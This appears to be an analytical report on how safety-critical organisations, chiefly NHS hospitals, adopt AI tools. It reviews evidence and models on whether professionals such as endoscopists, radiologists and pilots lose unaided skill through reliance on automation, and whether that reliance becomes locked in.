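There seem to be no official statistics or representative surveys of how many organisations use AI to review work or advise on decisions in aviation and air traffic control, nuclear power, process control, emergency services or child protection. The closest evidence for nuclear safety is a remark from a June 2024 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). Mark Peters of Battelle, a research organisation with nuclear and biological safety programmes, said that Battelle was at the earliest stage of fitting AI into its risk framework. His remark describes Battelle's safety rules more than its use of AI, and it is too old to serve as an estimate for 2026.

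The missing figures don't mean that use is low. A control room could have relied on AI for years without appearing in any survey. The medical figures are a poor substitute because hospitals differ from power stations in their regulation, suppliers and frequency of emergencies.

### Why surveys stop short of dependence

Clinical directors know whether their department has an AI tool, and doctors know roughly how often they use it, but neither can easily say what would happen without it, because it is available every day. Finding out requires a trial without the tool or good records of an outage. A survey could provide some evidence by asking when the tool last went down and what staff did that day.

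Many hospitals couldn't supply the records needed to tell whether their AI helps. The Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with researchers who evaluated a large NHS programme, describes many hospital trusts as poorly equipped to monitor what their AI does. Such trusts will also struggle to notice if it stops helping.

### From purchase to use

NHS England launched a £21 million fund for the same programme in July 2023, to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 hospital trusts, grouped into 12 regional networks. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied ten of the networks through interviews, meetings and documents.

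A panel in each network chose the tool. The panels included radiologists, radiographers, chest doctors and IT specialists, some of whom doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Every trust in a network had to use its panel's choice, even where local doctors preferred a supplier they already knew. Sixteen suppliers bid across the ten networks, and only two won. Most radiologists therefore had little say in which tool they got, and much of the programme came to depend on two companies.

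NHS England expected contracts for the AI tools to be signed by November 2023. In the three networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied most closely, the parties signed them in March, May and September 2024. Networks had no authority to sign for their trusts, and losing bidders raised objections, including legal challenges. The software then had to work with each hospital's IT systems, and the staff needed to install it were busy with patients. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts had the tools in clinical use. By June 2025, eighteen months after the planned start, 43 did.

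The networks also limited how much their hospitals could rely on the tools. Staff were to assess each scan themselves before looking at the AI's findings, so in principle every scan has a full human reading.

Nobody seems to have published a sound figure for how often hospitals abandon AI after a pilot. The 23 trusts still waiting in June 2025 were late, so they don't count as cases of abandonment. The Nuffield Trust interview mentions one trust that had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt. *The deployment has already happened*, a newsletter article, cites an estimate that fewer than 2% of published intensive-care algorithms reach the bedside, but most of the others presumably never reached a pilot. Even a completed pilot may not show whether a hospital should continue. STAT News' *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (2025) reports that it is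 hard for a community health system to prove that early alerts change doctors' decisions or get antibiotics to patients sooner.

Weak evidence of benefit doesn't necessarily slow a tool's spread. UCLH (2026), a London hospital trust, reported the results of LungIMPACT, the largest randomised trial of its kind. In five NHS trusts, AI flagged abnormal chest X-rays for radiologists to read first, while the rest of the care pathway stayed the same. This sped up one part of the process, but patients were not diagnosed with lung cancer significantly sooner.

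In June, the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* promised £20 million to extend chest X-ray AI from half of England's trusts to all of them by 2029. It cited early data in which radiologists took an average of four days to analyse scans, against eight days previously for the most complex cases. This comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes or differences in the cases. The tools may still help by catching cancers that radiologists miss, which LungIMPACT's test of prioritisation did not address. But once every trust has the tools, England will have no hospitals left in which to measure how well radiologists read chest X-rays without them.

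### The argument that safety-critical fields adopt slowly

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did, and will spread especially slowly where errors have serious consequences. The essay distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and getting people to use the product. These stages can progress at different speeds.

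The essay's evidence on high-stakes decisions comes from about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individual people, including whether a child will be maltreated. Most of these tools use simple statistical techniques that are decades old. The essay attributes this largely to safety, since it is hard to test a complex model for every situation it will be used in. Its example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, made by Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software. The tool did well in testing partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

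The sepsis tool is a weak example of slow adoption because hospitals were already using it when it failed. Its failure shows that complex models can be unsafe, but not that hospitals wait for proof of safety before adopting them.

The essay also argues, independently of safety, that organisations have to rearrange their work before they benefit from a new technology, and that this takes time. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around the production line. The essay therefore recommends that statistics measure how intensively people use AI as well as how many have tried it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

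The 2026 figures on availability count against the prediction. The share of British cancer centres using AI rose from 63% to 81% in a year, and chest X-ray AI reached half of England's trusts within three years of the fund's launch. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* announces a faster rollout of an AI tool that directs patients to the right service, which is a form of screening. The evidence on how intensively AI is used fits the prediction better. Most hospital doctors who use AI rarely use it for diagnosis, and most radiology departments that use it to interpret scans notice no change in their workload.

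Most British cancer centres use AI to outline organs for radiotherapy planning and say that it saves them work, even though a badly drawn outline can send radiation into a healthy organ. This is stronger evidence against the essay than a rise in availability, because a defender could accept that AI tools are more available and reply that use is still shallow. Perhaps AI outlining spread quickly because an oncologist can see whether an outline follows the edge of an organ, and would have had to approve the plan anyway. If so, how easily the output can be checked may matter more for adoption than how much harm an error could do.

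Contracts, IT systems and a shortage of staff time delayed the NHS's AI tools at least as much as doubts about their safety, so the delays fit the argument about organisations better than the one about safety. They also lasted months, much less than the decades predicted in the essay.

### The partial adoption trap

*The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which organisations' use of AI does not necessarily deepen with time, as it should if they are only slow to rearrange their work. The main example is an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and writes the notes. A doctor can use it just to finish the notes sooner. The health service hopes clinics will also see more patients, but this requires new booking patterns, different support from other staff, and enough doctors who change their schedules together.

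Each doctor in the model chooses between rejection, partial adoption and genuine adoption. With invented numbers, the payoffs might be:

| Strategy | What the doctor does | Private benefit | Cost | Share of the clinic's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Writes notes as before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial adoption | Uses the scribe, keeps the old schedule | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Genuine adoption | Uses the scribe and reorganises the schedule | 2 | 5 | 8, if enough others do the same |

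What counts as "enough" depends on effective adoption:

effective adoption = share of genuine adopters + γ × share of partial adopters

Here γ is the contribution of a partial adopter, which is at least 0 and less than 1. Suppose γ is 0.2 and the clinic's gain appears once effective adoption passes 60%. (Ercole has the gain rise steeply but smoothly around the threshold instead of all at once.) In a clinic of 100 doctors who all use the scribe, the tipping point is 50 genuine adopters, because 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 60.

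Ercole assumes that doctors copy whatever is working better than average. Partial adoption always has a net benefit of 3 − 1 = 2, while rejection has none, so rejection dies out. With 49 genuine adopters, each gets 2 − 5 = −3, and they drift back to their old schedules until everyone is a partial adopter. With 51, each gets 2 − 5 + 8 = 5, and the others follow them until everyone is a genuine adopter. Both end states are stable, so a clinic that starts with only a few genuine adopters will end up trapped in partial adoption.

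Doctors' mistrust of the hospital can make the trap inescapable. The hospital might promise them a share of the gain, perhaps as time for training, and later fill that time with more patients. If doctors expect to receive only 4 of the promised 8, genuine adoption is worth 1 to them even when everybody does it, and partial adoption is the only stable state left. Colleagues who resent anyone breaking with routine make the problem worse. Ercole therefore recommends that hospitals agree by contract how gains will be shared before they introduce a tool, and ask whole teams to adopt it together.

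Everyone uses the scribe in both of the model's stable states, so an ordinary survey would find 100% uptake in each. This makes the model hard to test against existing statistics, and Ercole has not fitted it to data. The LungIMPACT results are consistent with the model, since AI that reordered the queue did little for patients while the rest of the pathway stayed the same. A trial that also changed the pathway would test whether patients benefit more when both change.

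The census is weaker evidence for a trap. Nearly three-quarters of departments using AI to interpret scans saw no effect on workload, as one might expect in a trap, but some had installed it within the previous year and others may have bought a tool that isn't much use. Ercole also expects the trap mainly for tools that require a whole pathway to change, so it should not stop the spread of software that helps one radiologist read one scan. Following the same hospitals for several years would help tell a trap from a delay, by showing whether those that installed a tool early have since reorganised around it.

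The model predicts that organisations caught in the trap will have AI everywhere but depend on it little, rather than being locked in by high use. Their rotas, budgets and booking systems will still be those of a hospital without AI, so they could easily go back.

Lock-in could still occur in the model's other stable state. Ercole assumes that once a clinic passes the threshold, the burden of the new way of working shrinks as old routines are forgotten, and that it doesn't rise again if the clinic slips back. In the example, full adoption is stable at first only if each doctor's share of the gain is above 5. Once the burden has fallen from 5 to zero, any share above zero is enough. A reorganised clinic would therefore keep a tool whose benefit dropped from 8 to 1, even though a clinic that had never reorganised would not do so for a benefit of 1. This hysteresis arises without anyone losing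 clinical skill.

Partial adoption in Ercole's sense can also involve heavy use. A radiologist who consults AI on every scan, in a department that has changed nothing else, is a partial adopter. The department could cancel its software without changing its rota, but it may still depend on the tool if years of reading scans with AI have weakened its radiologists' unaided performance.

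## Do people lose the ability to do the work unaided?

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports an American survey, published in June 2026, in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. This doesn't show that they have lost skills, and few researchers have measured how well professionals work once the AI is turned off.

A doctor might do worse without AI for several reasons, and the reason affects how hard it is for the hospital to stop using AI. She may be paying less attention because she is used to the AI catching things, and a few weeks without it might fix that. She may have lost a skill she once had, in which case the hospital has to retrain her. Or she may have learned the job with AI and never acquired the skill, in which case the hospital needs time to train her and somebody who can still teach it.

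### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel, mainly to find and remove adenomas. These are benign polyps that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems for colonoscopy analyse the live video and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

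*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system then turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without AI in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, while the doctors got used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

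Before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. At the old rate they would have found them in about 184, so if the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about 39 more people. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

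On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. This was about three points higher than on days without AI, a difference that could easily be chance, and about three points lower than before the doctors had AI at all. A hospital that compared only its AI days with its other days would conclude that the tool had raised the rate, and would miss the fall since adoption. Budzyń and colleagues point out a related problem for randomised trials of these systems: if doctors in the comparison group also use AI on other days, their unaided results may be worse than they used to be, which would make the AI look better than it is.

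### Other explanations for the fall

The patients changed at the same time as the centres introduced AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the four centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 eligible examinations in the period before AI was introduced and 1,382, with and without AI, in the period after. Rosenbluth points out in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that doctors with nearly twice as many patients may have given each of them less attention. People from further down a waiting list may also have had fewer adenomas.

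The researchers could check part of this. The median age of patients fell from 62 before to 59 afterwards, which should have lowered the detection rate, because doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. But the share of men rose, which should have raised the rate, since men have more adenomas. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. However, the adjustment only split patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over, and the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had been sent for a colonoscopy.

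The fall was also very uneven. The published counts give these rates for each centre:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The centres with the highest initial rates fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that weaker centres had less room to fall, but they also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Without Centre 3, the overall rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, and chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in twelve. The five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the shortfall. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. A general effect of AI on doctors should be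 spread more evenly than this, although 19 people are too few to show much about any subgroup.

Johan Hulleman, a researcher in Manchester who studies how people rely on AI, also doubts the result. He told Michigan Public's *Research suggests doctors might quickly become dependent on AI* (2025) that three months seems to him a very short time to lose a skill built up over 26 years. He also points out that nobody knows how many polyps the patients really had.

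Hulleman's point about timing is a good argument against lost skill, but it doesn't count against the explanation favoured by Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study. Romańczyk suspects that doctors unconsciously wait for the green box and look less carefully in the meantime. A habit like that could form within weeks. Hulleman's own research makes this explanation plausible, since he found that non-experts searched mammograms less well when they knew they could call up AI help by pressing a button.

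van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, offer a more benign reading. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and put the effort elsewhere. An endoscopist might spend less time scanning each frame and more time exposing hidden folds of the bowel. The letter calls this skill reallocation and considers it unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. It may well happen, but it doesn't explain why the doctors also found fewer adenomas on AI days than before. If they were exposing more of the bowel and the AI was watching the screen, they should have found more.

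In a reply printed after the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori describe their study as a source of hypotheses and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real. That seems right, because the fall is large enough to take seriously but a change in the patients could explain much of it.

### Studies that found no loss

In a much longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) installed AI in half of the endoscopy rooms at one centre and tracked detection from January 2021 to December 2023. The analysis covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was installed kept improving, while the other doctors neither improved nor declined.

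Three years is a far better test of lasting loss than three months, but doctors also improve with practice over that time. If three years of experience added four points to a doctor's detection rate and reliance on AI took away three, the rate would rise by one point and nobody would suspect a loss. Detecting that loss would require a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, but everyone in this study used it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, welcomes the findings but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

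A stable detection rate may also hide changes in what doctors find, because a tiny adenoma counts as much towards the rate as a large one. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that the Japanese doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of examinations without AI and 0.7% of those with it, and suggested that the AI was distracting them with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* attributes the gap to small numbers, 47 cancers in all, and to unmeasured differences between the patients. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so it seems unlikely that doctors missed many of them because the AI's on-screen markers distracted them.

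*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that removed the AI after doctors had used it, which neither the Polish nor the Japanese study did. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies each without AI, then 100 with it, then 100 after its removal. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that Norway's national registry uses because it needs no laboratory result.

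The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after losing it. None of these differences was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two between the first and last phases, so a lasting drop as big as the Polish one is unlikely, but the trial could have missed a smaller one. The AI also didn't help the experienced doctors while they had it. Some endoscopists found its alert sound disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that the experienced ones were less inclined to use it well. Doctors who largely ignore a tool are unlikely to lose skill by using it, so the trial is a weaker test of what happens to doctors who rely on it.

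| Study | Doctors | When they worked without AI | Unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19, all experienced | On days between AI days, over three months | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53, no novices | In rooms without AI, over three years | Stayed level or improved |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After the clinics removed the AI | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |

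These results can all be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect fades once they stop using it. This fits Romańczyk's green box explanation better than a loss of skill. The Japanese results are harder to explain this way, because those doctors also alternated between AI and unaided work but showed no decline. Perhaps they learned from the AI, or perhaps the waiting list caused most of the Polish decline.

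The difference between inattention and lost skill is crucial for lock-in. A hospital whose doctors look less carefully while AI is around depends on the tool and would miss more adenomas if it failed. But if its doctors recover within weeks, the hospital can return to unaided colonoscopy fairly easily. The colonoscopy studies so far give some reason to expect this short-lived dependence among experienced doctors, but little reason to expect lasting dependence. There is even less evidence from other parts of medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study.

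### What pilots keep and what they lose

Automation has a much longer history in aircraft and industrial plants. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to monitor the system and take over when it fails, so those people get little practice. Their manual control becomes less finely timed, and when they take over they may overcorrect and make the process swing further from its target. They also lose quick access to what they know, because people recall quickly only what they use often. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training.

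Her paper is an argument, and simulator studies later showed which abilities suffer. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand, using basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few landings a month, kept to the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. Budzyń and his co-authors cite this study in their reply as evidence that automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. More precisely, it shows that skill depends on recent practice, because short-haul pilots also fly mostly on autopilot but land far more often.

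*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler, 2014) reports an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, which included keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in navigation and recognising instrument failures. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

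The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because a long-haul pilot can be less precise than a short-haul colleague and still land safely. Together, they suggest that well-practised manual skills fade slowly, starting with precision, while the ability to keep track of a situation and notice a fault is more fragile. If the same is true in other fields, skill loss could be a greater problem in review and decision support, where nearly all the work consists of noticing and judging, and where people such as radiologists have no comparable manual skill to fall back on.

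The link between mind-wandering and poor performance also suggests that inattention, as well as disuse, contributes to the loss of skill. A pilot who follows what the autopilot is doing and works out what it should do next is practising the mental part of flying without touching the controls. A radiologist who forms her own opinion before looking at the AI's finding gets similar practice. This may be one reason why people who use the same tool for the same number of years can end up with different abilities. It remains a hypothesis, because pilots who find navigation difficult may also be more likely to let their minds wander.

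Both simulator studies compare different pilots at a single point in time. They don't follow the same pilots from a less automated cockpit to a more automated one, so they can't show how quickly a skill declines.

### People who learn with AI

Bainbridge also saw a problem that takes a generation to appear. In 1983, most operators of automated plants had run them by hand earlier in their careers. She warned that the automation relied on skills that their successors could not be expected to have. Experienced endoscopists who start using AI today are like those first operators, and trainees who have never worked without it are like the successors.

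The clearest experiment on learning tested software engineers. The AI company Anthropic ran it, and Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published it in January 2026. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů*, 52 engineers worked on a basic coding task with a software library new to them. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant. They then took a quiz on what they had learned. Lenharo reports that the engineers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was especially large on questions about diagnosing errors in code.

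Random assignment makes this experiment much stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the colonoscopy studies. But it measures learning. The engineers hadn't known the library beforehand, so the result can't show that an engineer who already knows a library will forget it. It also covers only one short task. The kind of question the AI group got wrong is still worrying for safety-critical work, because an engineer who reviews AI-written code is there to find errors.

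Liu and colleagues (2026) found in experiments that people did worse on their own after AI had helped them, and gave up sooner. Giving up sooner is a change in effort, so part of the decline may be more like the doctors' waiting for a green box than a failure to learn.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered too. In the engineer trial, those who left most of the work to the AI had the most difficulty, and those who took a more active part did better. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so the active ones may have done better because they were keener to learn.

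In colonoscopy, the evidence on trainees is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each did at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, and the study then examined the first 1,000 each did independently, all without AI.

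| First 1,000 independent colonoscopies, all without AI | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Sessile lesions found (flat growths that are easy to miss) | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Time spent inspecting the bowel | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

Orzeszko and colleagues think that the AI's frequent alerts taught the trainees to inspect the bowel more thoroughly. The extra minute supports this, though the records lacked inspection times for 38% of examinations.

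The study had 6,000 patients but only six doctors, which makes it small for a question about doctors. The doctors were also not randomly assigned to their training. Detection rates among trainees elsewhere have ranged from 14% to 36%. If individual doctors typically differ from the average by five points, whatever their training, two groups of three would often differ by four points or more by chance, so a five-point gap is weak evidence about the effect of AI. At most, the study shows that people can learn to find adenomas well with AI present, since the three doctors who trained with it did.

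The Norwegian trial also included seven less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate for larger polyps rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after the clinics removed it. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for which doctor did each examination, they found practically no change from before the AI, because the doctors who did most of the examinations in the last phase had found more polyps from the start. That estimate doesn't adjust for differences between patients. Patients were older in the last phase, and older patients have more polyps, so the estimate could hide a small loss of skill. These doctors seem to have improved only while they had the tool and learned little from it, but there is no clear sign that they lost any ability.

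An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that AI might serve as a crutch, hiding a trainee's weaknesses until it is removed. In the Norwegian trial, AI did act as a crutch, but the doctors' unaided performance was not measurably worse than before. However, these doctors had already learned to do colonoscopies unaided, and the editorial's warning is about people who haven't.

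The results for the engineers and the endoscopists may differ because the tools leave learners different work to do. An engineer who uses AI to write code gets a finished answer and can accept it without understanding it. A trainee endoscopist sees a box on the colonoscopy screen, but she still has to steer the camera there, decide whether the growth is an adenoma and remove it. She later learns from a laboratory report whether she was right, so over time she gets many worked examples with feedback. If this explanation is correct, a tool that marks a suspicious part of a scan should harm learning less than one that writes the whole report. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning radiology trainees to one tool or the other and examining them all without AI at the end of the year.

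### What the studies don't measure

Nobody knows how long recovery takes. Romańczyk said in Science in Poland's *Polish study finds AI may affect doctors' diagnostic accuracy* that his team could not tell whether detection returned to its old level after the AI was removed, because the groups of patients had changed. The Norwegian trial calculated a single rate from all the examinations each doctor did after losing the AI, so its results can't show whether a doctor never declined or declined and recovered within 20 examinations. Its doctors had also used AI for months rather than years. People who stop doing a task for much longer may forget how to do it, as accountants did after more than a decade with an automated system. The difficulty of regaining lost skills is a large part of what would lock an organisation in, and it is still mostly guesswork.

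Effects over several years are almost as uncertain. The Japanese study lasted long enough but had no comparison group of doctors who went without AI. Such doctors are getting harder to find as the tools spread. Hospitals can still collect some evidence by recording performance with and without AI separately, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend, provided they start before introducing the tool.

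All of these studies also measure individuals, while a hospital depends on teams. Suppose that two radiologists read every mammogram, that each misses 20% of cancers, and that their misses are unrelated. Together they miss 4%. If each loses enough skill to miss 30%, the pair misses 9%, so a 50% rise in each reader's miss rate more than doubles the pair's. The pair does worse still if years with the same AI have taught both readers to overlook the same cancers. But a team can also be more resilient than its members, because two or three people who have stayed in practice can take the hard cases and teach the rest. How quickly a department recovers may therefore depend more on whether those people still work there than on how much unaided skill its staff have lost on average.

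## Can skill loss alone make AI use self-sustaining?

Experiments haven't yet settled how much unaided skill people lose when they rely on AI. Several models from 2026 assume the loss is large. In most of them, the loss can keep a group using a tool that does worse than its members once did without it, within some range of conditions. The width of that range depends on assumptions that fit hospitals and control rooms to varying degrees.

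### Why a dependent group might not go back

One of the simplest models comes from Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. Everyone in a large group does the same task, either unaided or with AI. Unaided work is worth the person's skill, s, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 1 (a practised expert). Work with AI is worth b, whoever does it. Skill grows while a person works unaided and decays while they use AI:

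unaided: rate of change of s = λ(1 − s)

with AI: rate of change of s = −λs

Now and then, each person looks at the results of a randomly chosen colleague. If that colleague works the other way, the person switches with probability

½ + 0.4 × (colleague's result − own result)

Suppose b is 0.6. An expert who looks at an AI user switches with probability 0.34, and an AI user who looks at an expert switches with probability 0.66. An AI user who switches may be disappointed, because she has copied the expert's way of working without gaining the expert's skill.

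Lambiotte suggests an illustrative timescale on which people reconsider how they work about once a week and skills adapt over about five weeks, so the rate of skill change, λ, is 0.2 per week. The results depend on ρ, the ratio of λ to the rate at which people switch between the two ways of working. If people look at a colleague once a week and copy them about half the time, they switch at a rate of 0.5 per week, so ρ is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

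In a group of experts who all work unaided, the first person to try AI gets a result of b while everyone else gets 1. Her colleagues copy her more readily than she copies them only if b is above 1, so the group adopts AI only if it beats expert work. The speed of skill loss does not affect this threshold, because nobody has lost any skill yet.

Suppose everyone in a group has used AI for so long that their skill is 0, and one person goes back to working unaided. After t weeks, her skill is 1 − e^(−0.2t). If b is 0.6, she needs about 4.6 weeks to match the AI users around her. But each week she compares herself with a colleague who is doing better, and on average she gives up in less than two weeks.

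A return to unaided work spreads only if each such holdout converts more than one colleague before giving up, and each convert also starts with no skill. Lambiotte shows that this happens when a holdout's skill, averaged over the time she holds out, is greater than b. If results had almost no influence on copying, holdouts would give up at a rate of 0.5 per week and their average skill would be

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29, or in general ρ/(1 + ρ)

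With the copying rule above, the figure is 0.32, because the least skilled holdouts give up first. In simulations with 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users, the chance of a return vanished as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

The group is therefore bistable when b is between 0.32 and 1. A group of experts would never adopt a tool with b = 0.6, but a group that already relied on it would keep it. Without skill loss, both thresholds would be 1. Skill loss and imitation are enough to produce the two stable states in Lambiotte's model, whereas in Solé and Ruffini's model they came from the support that independent workers give one another.

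Because of skill loss, people here lose some output at first when they leave the tool. They lose more the longer they have used it, which is one of the signs of lock-in, but the lost output isn't necessarily large. If the whole group gave up a tool worth 0.6 on the same day, its results would be worse for 4.6 weeks and better from then on, and after about 11 weeks it would have made up all the lost output. The group keeps using the tool because people switch one at a time and compare only their current results.

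A manager could end this kind of lock-in by having everyone practise for a few weeks. In safety-critical work, however, people could die if staff practised on real cases. A hospital would therefore have to retrain its radiologists on old scans or under supervision, which requires spare staff.

### Relearning and forgetting

Skills may not return as fast as they fade, so Lambiotte also gives relearning and erosion separate rates. The return threshold depends only on the relearning rate, because a holdout in a fully dependent group starts with no skill, however quickly she lost it. Doubling the relearning rate from 0.2 to 0.4 per week raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, so the group gives up a declining tool sooner.

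The erosion rate matters while the group is still mixed. Some of the people working unaided have recently come back from AI, and the faster skill fades, the worse their results are. This makes AI look better by comparison, so fewer AI users are enough to tip the group. For a tool worth 0.6 and a relearning rate of 0.2:

| Erosion rate per week | Return threshold | Share of AI users at which the group tips |
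|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 59% |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 48% |

The shares in the last column apply to groups whose skills have had time to adjust to the way they work. In other groups, the outcome also depends on who holds the skill. Lambiotte simulated groups that all started with 70% AI users and an average skill of 0.6. Groups went back to unaided work when most of the people working unaided were skilled, and became fully dependent on AI when the AI users held most of the skill. A given amount of skill affected the outcome about three times as much if it belonged to someone working unaided, because an AI user's skill keeps fading until they switch back.

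A hospital that knew only its rate of AI use and its average test score could misjudge whether skill loss had made its AI use self-sustaining. It would also need to know how quickly people relearn lost skills, which the colonoscopy studies didn't measure.

### Temporary advantages

So far, people in the model have only adopted ways of working that a colleague already uses. Lambiotte next gives them a 2% chance of choosing at random each time they reconsider, to represent things like curiosity, new recruits and outages. This makes change easier in both directions, because there is always somebody to imitate. The bistable range therefore shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.82.

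Suppose a tool's benefit is 0.6 and a skilled group mostly ignores it. The benefit then doubles to 1.2, perhaps because the supplier cuts its price, and later returns to 0.6. Lambiotte ran 20 simulations of 10,000 people for each length of price cut. When the cut lasted 15 weeks, every group went back to working mostly unaided. With a 16-week cut, 30% of the groups were still using AI long after the price went back up, and with a 17-week cut, all of them were.

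A discount of about four months therefore has a permanent effect in this model, much as a temporary order from a manager can in the threshold models of spread. The discount has to last long enough for the first few users to multiply and for the new users to lose skill. If people choose at random only 0.5% of the time, there are fewer users to start from and the critical length rises to about 24 weeks. It also depends on how fast skill fades:

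| Time to lose half of one's skill | Length of price cut that locks in half the groups |
|---|---|
| 14 weeks | 37 weeks |
| 7 weeks | 21 weeks |
| 3.5 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 12 days | 13 weeks |
| 6 days | 11 weeks |

Experienced professionals probably lose skill far more slowly than this. Even if the whole fall in the Polish colonoscopy study was due to lost skill, the doctors lost about a fifth of their skill in three months, or roughly 2% a week. Lambiotte's fitted formula for the critical length, 9.1 + 1.4 ÷ (weekly erosion rate), gives about 79 weeks at that rate. This is well outside the range of the simulations, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a short free trial is unlikely to lock in a hospital through skill loss, though several years of subsidised use might.

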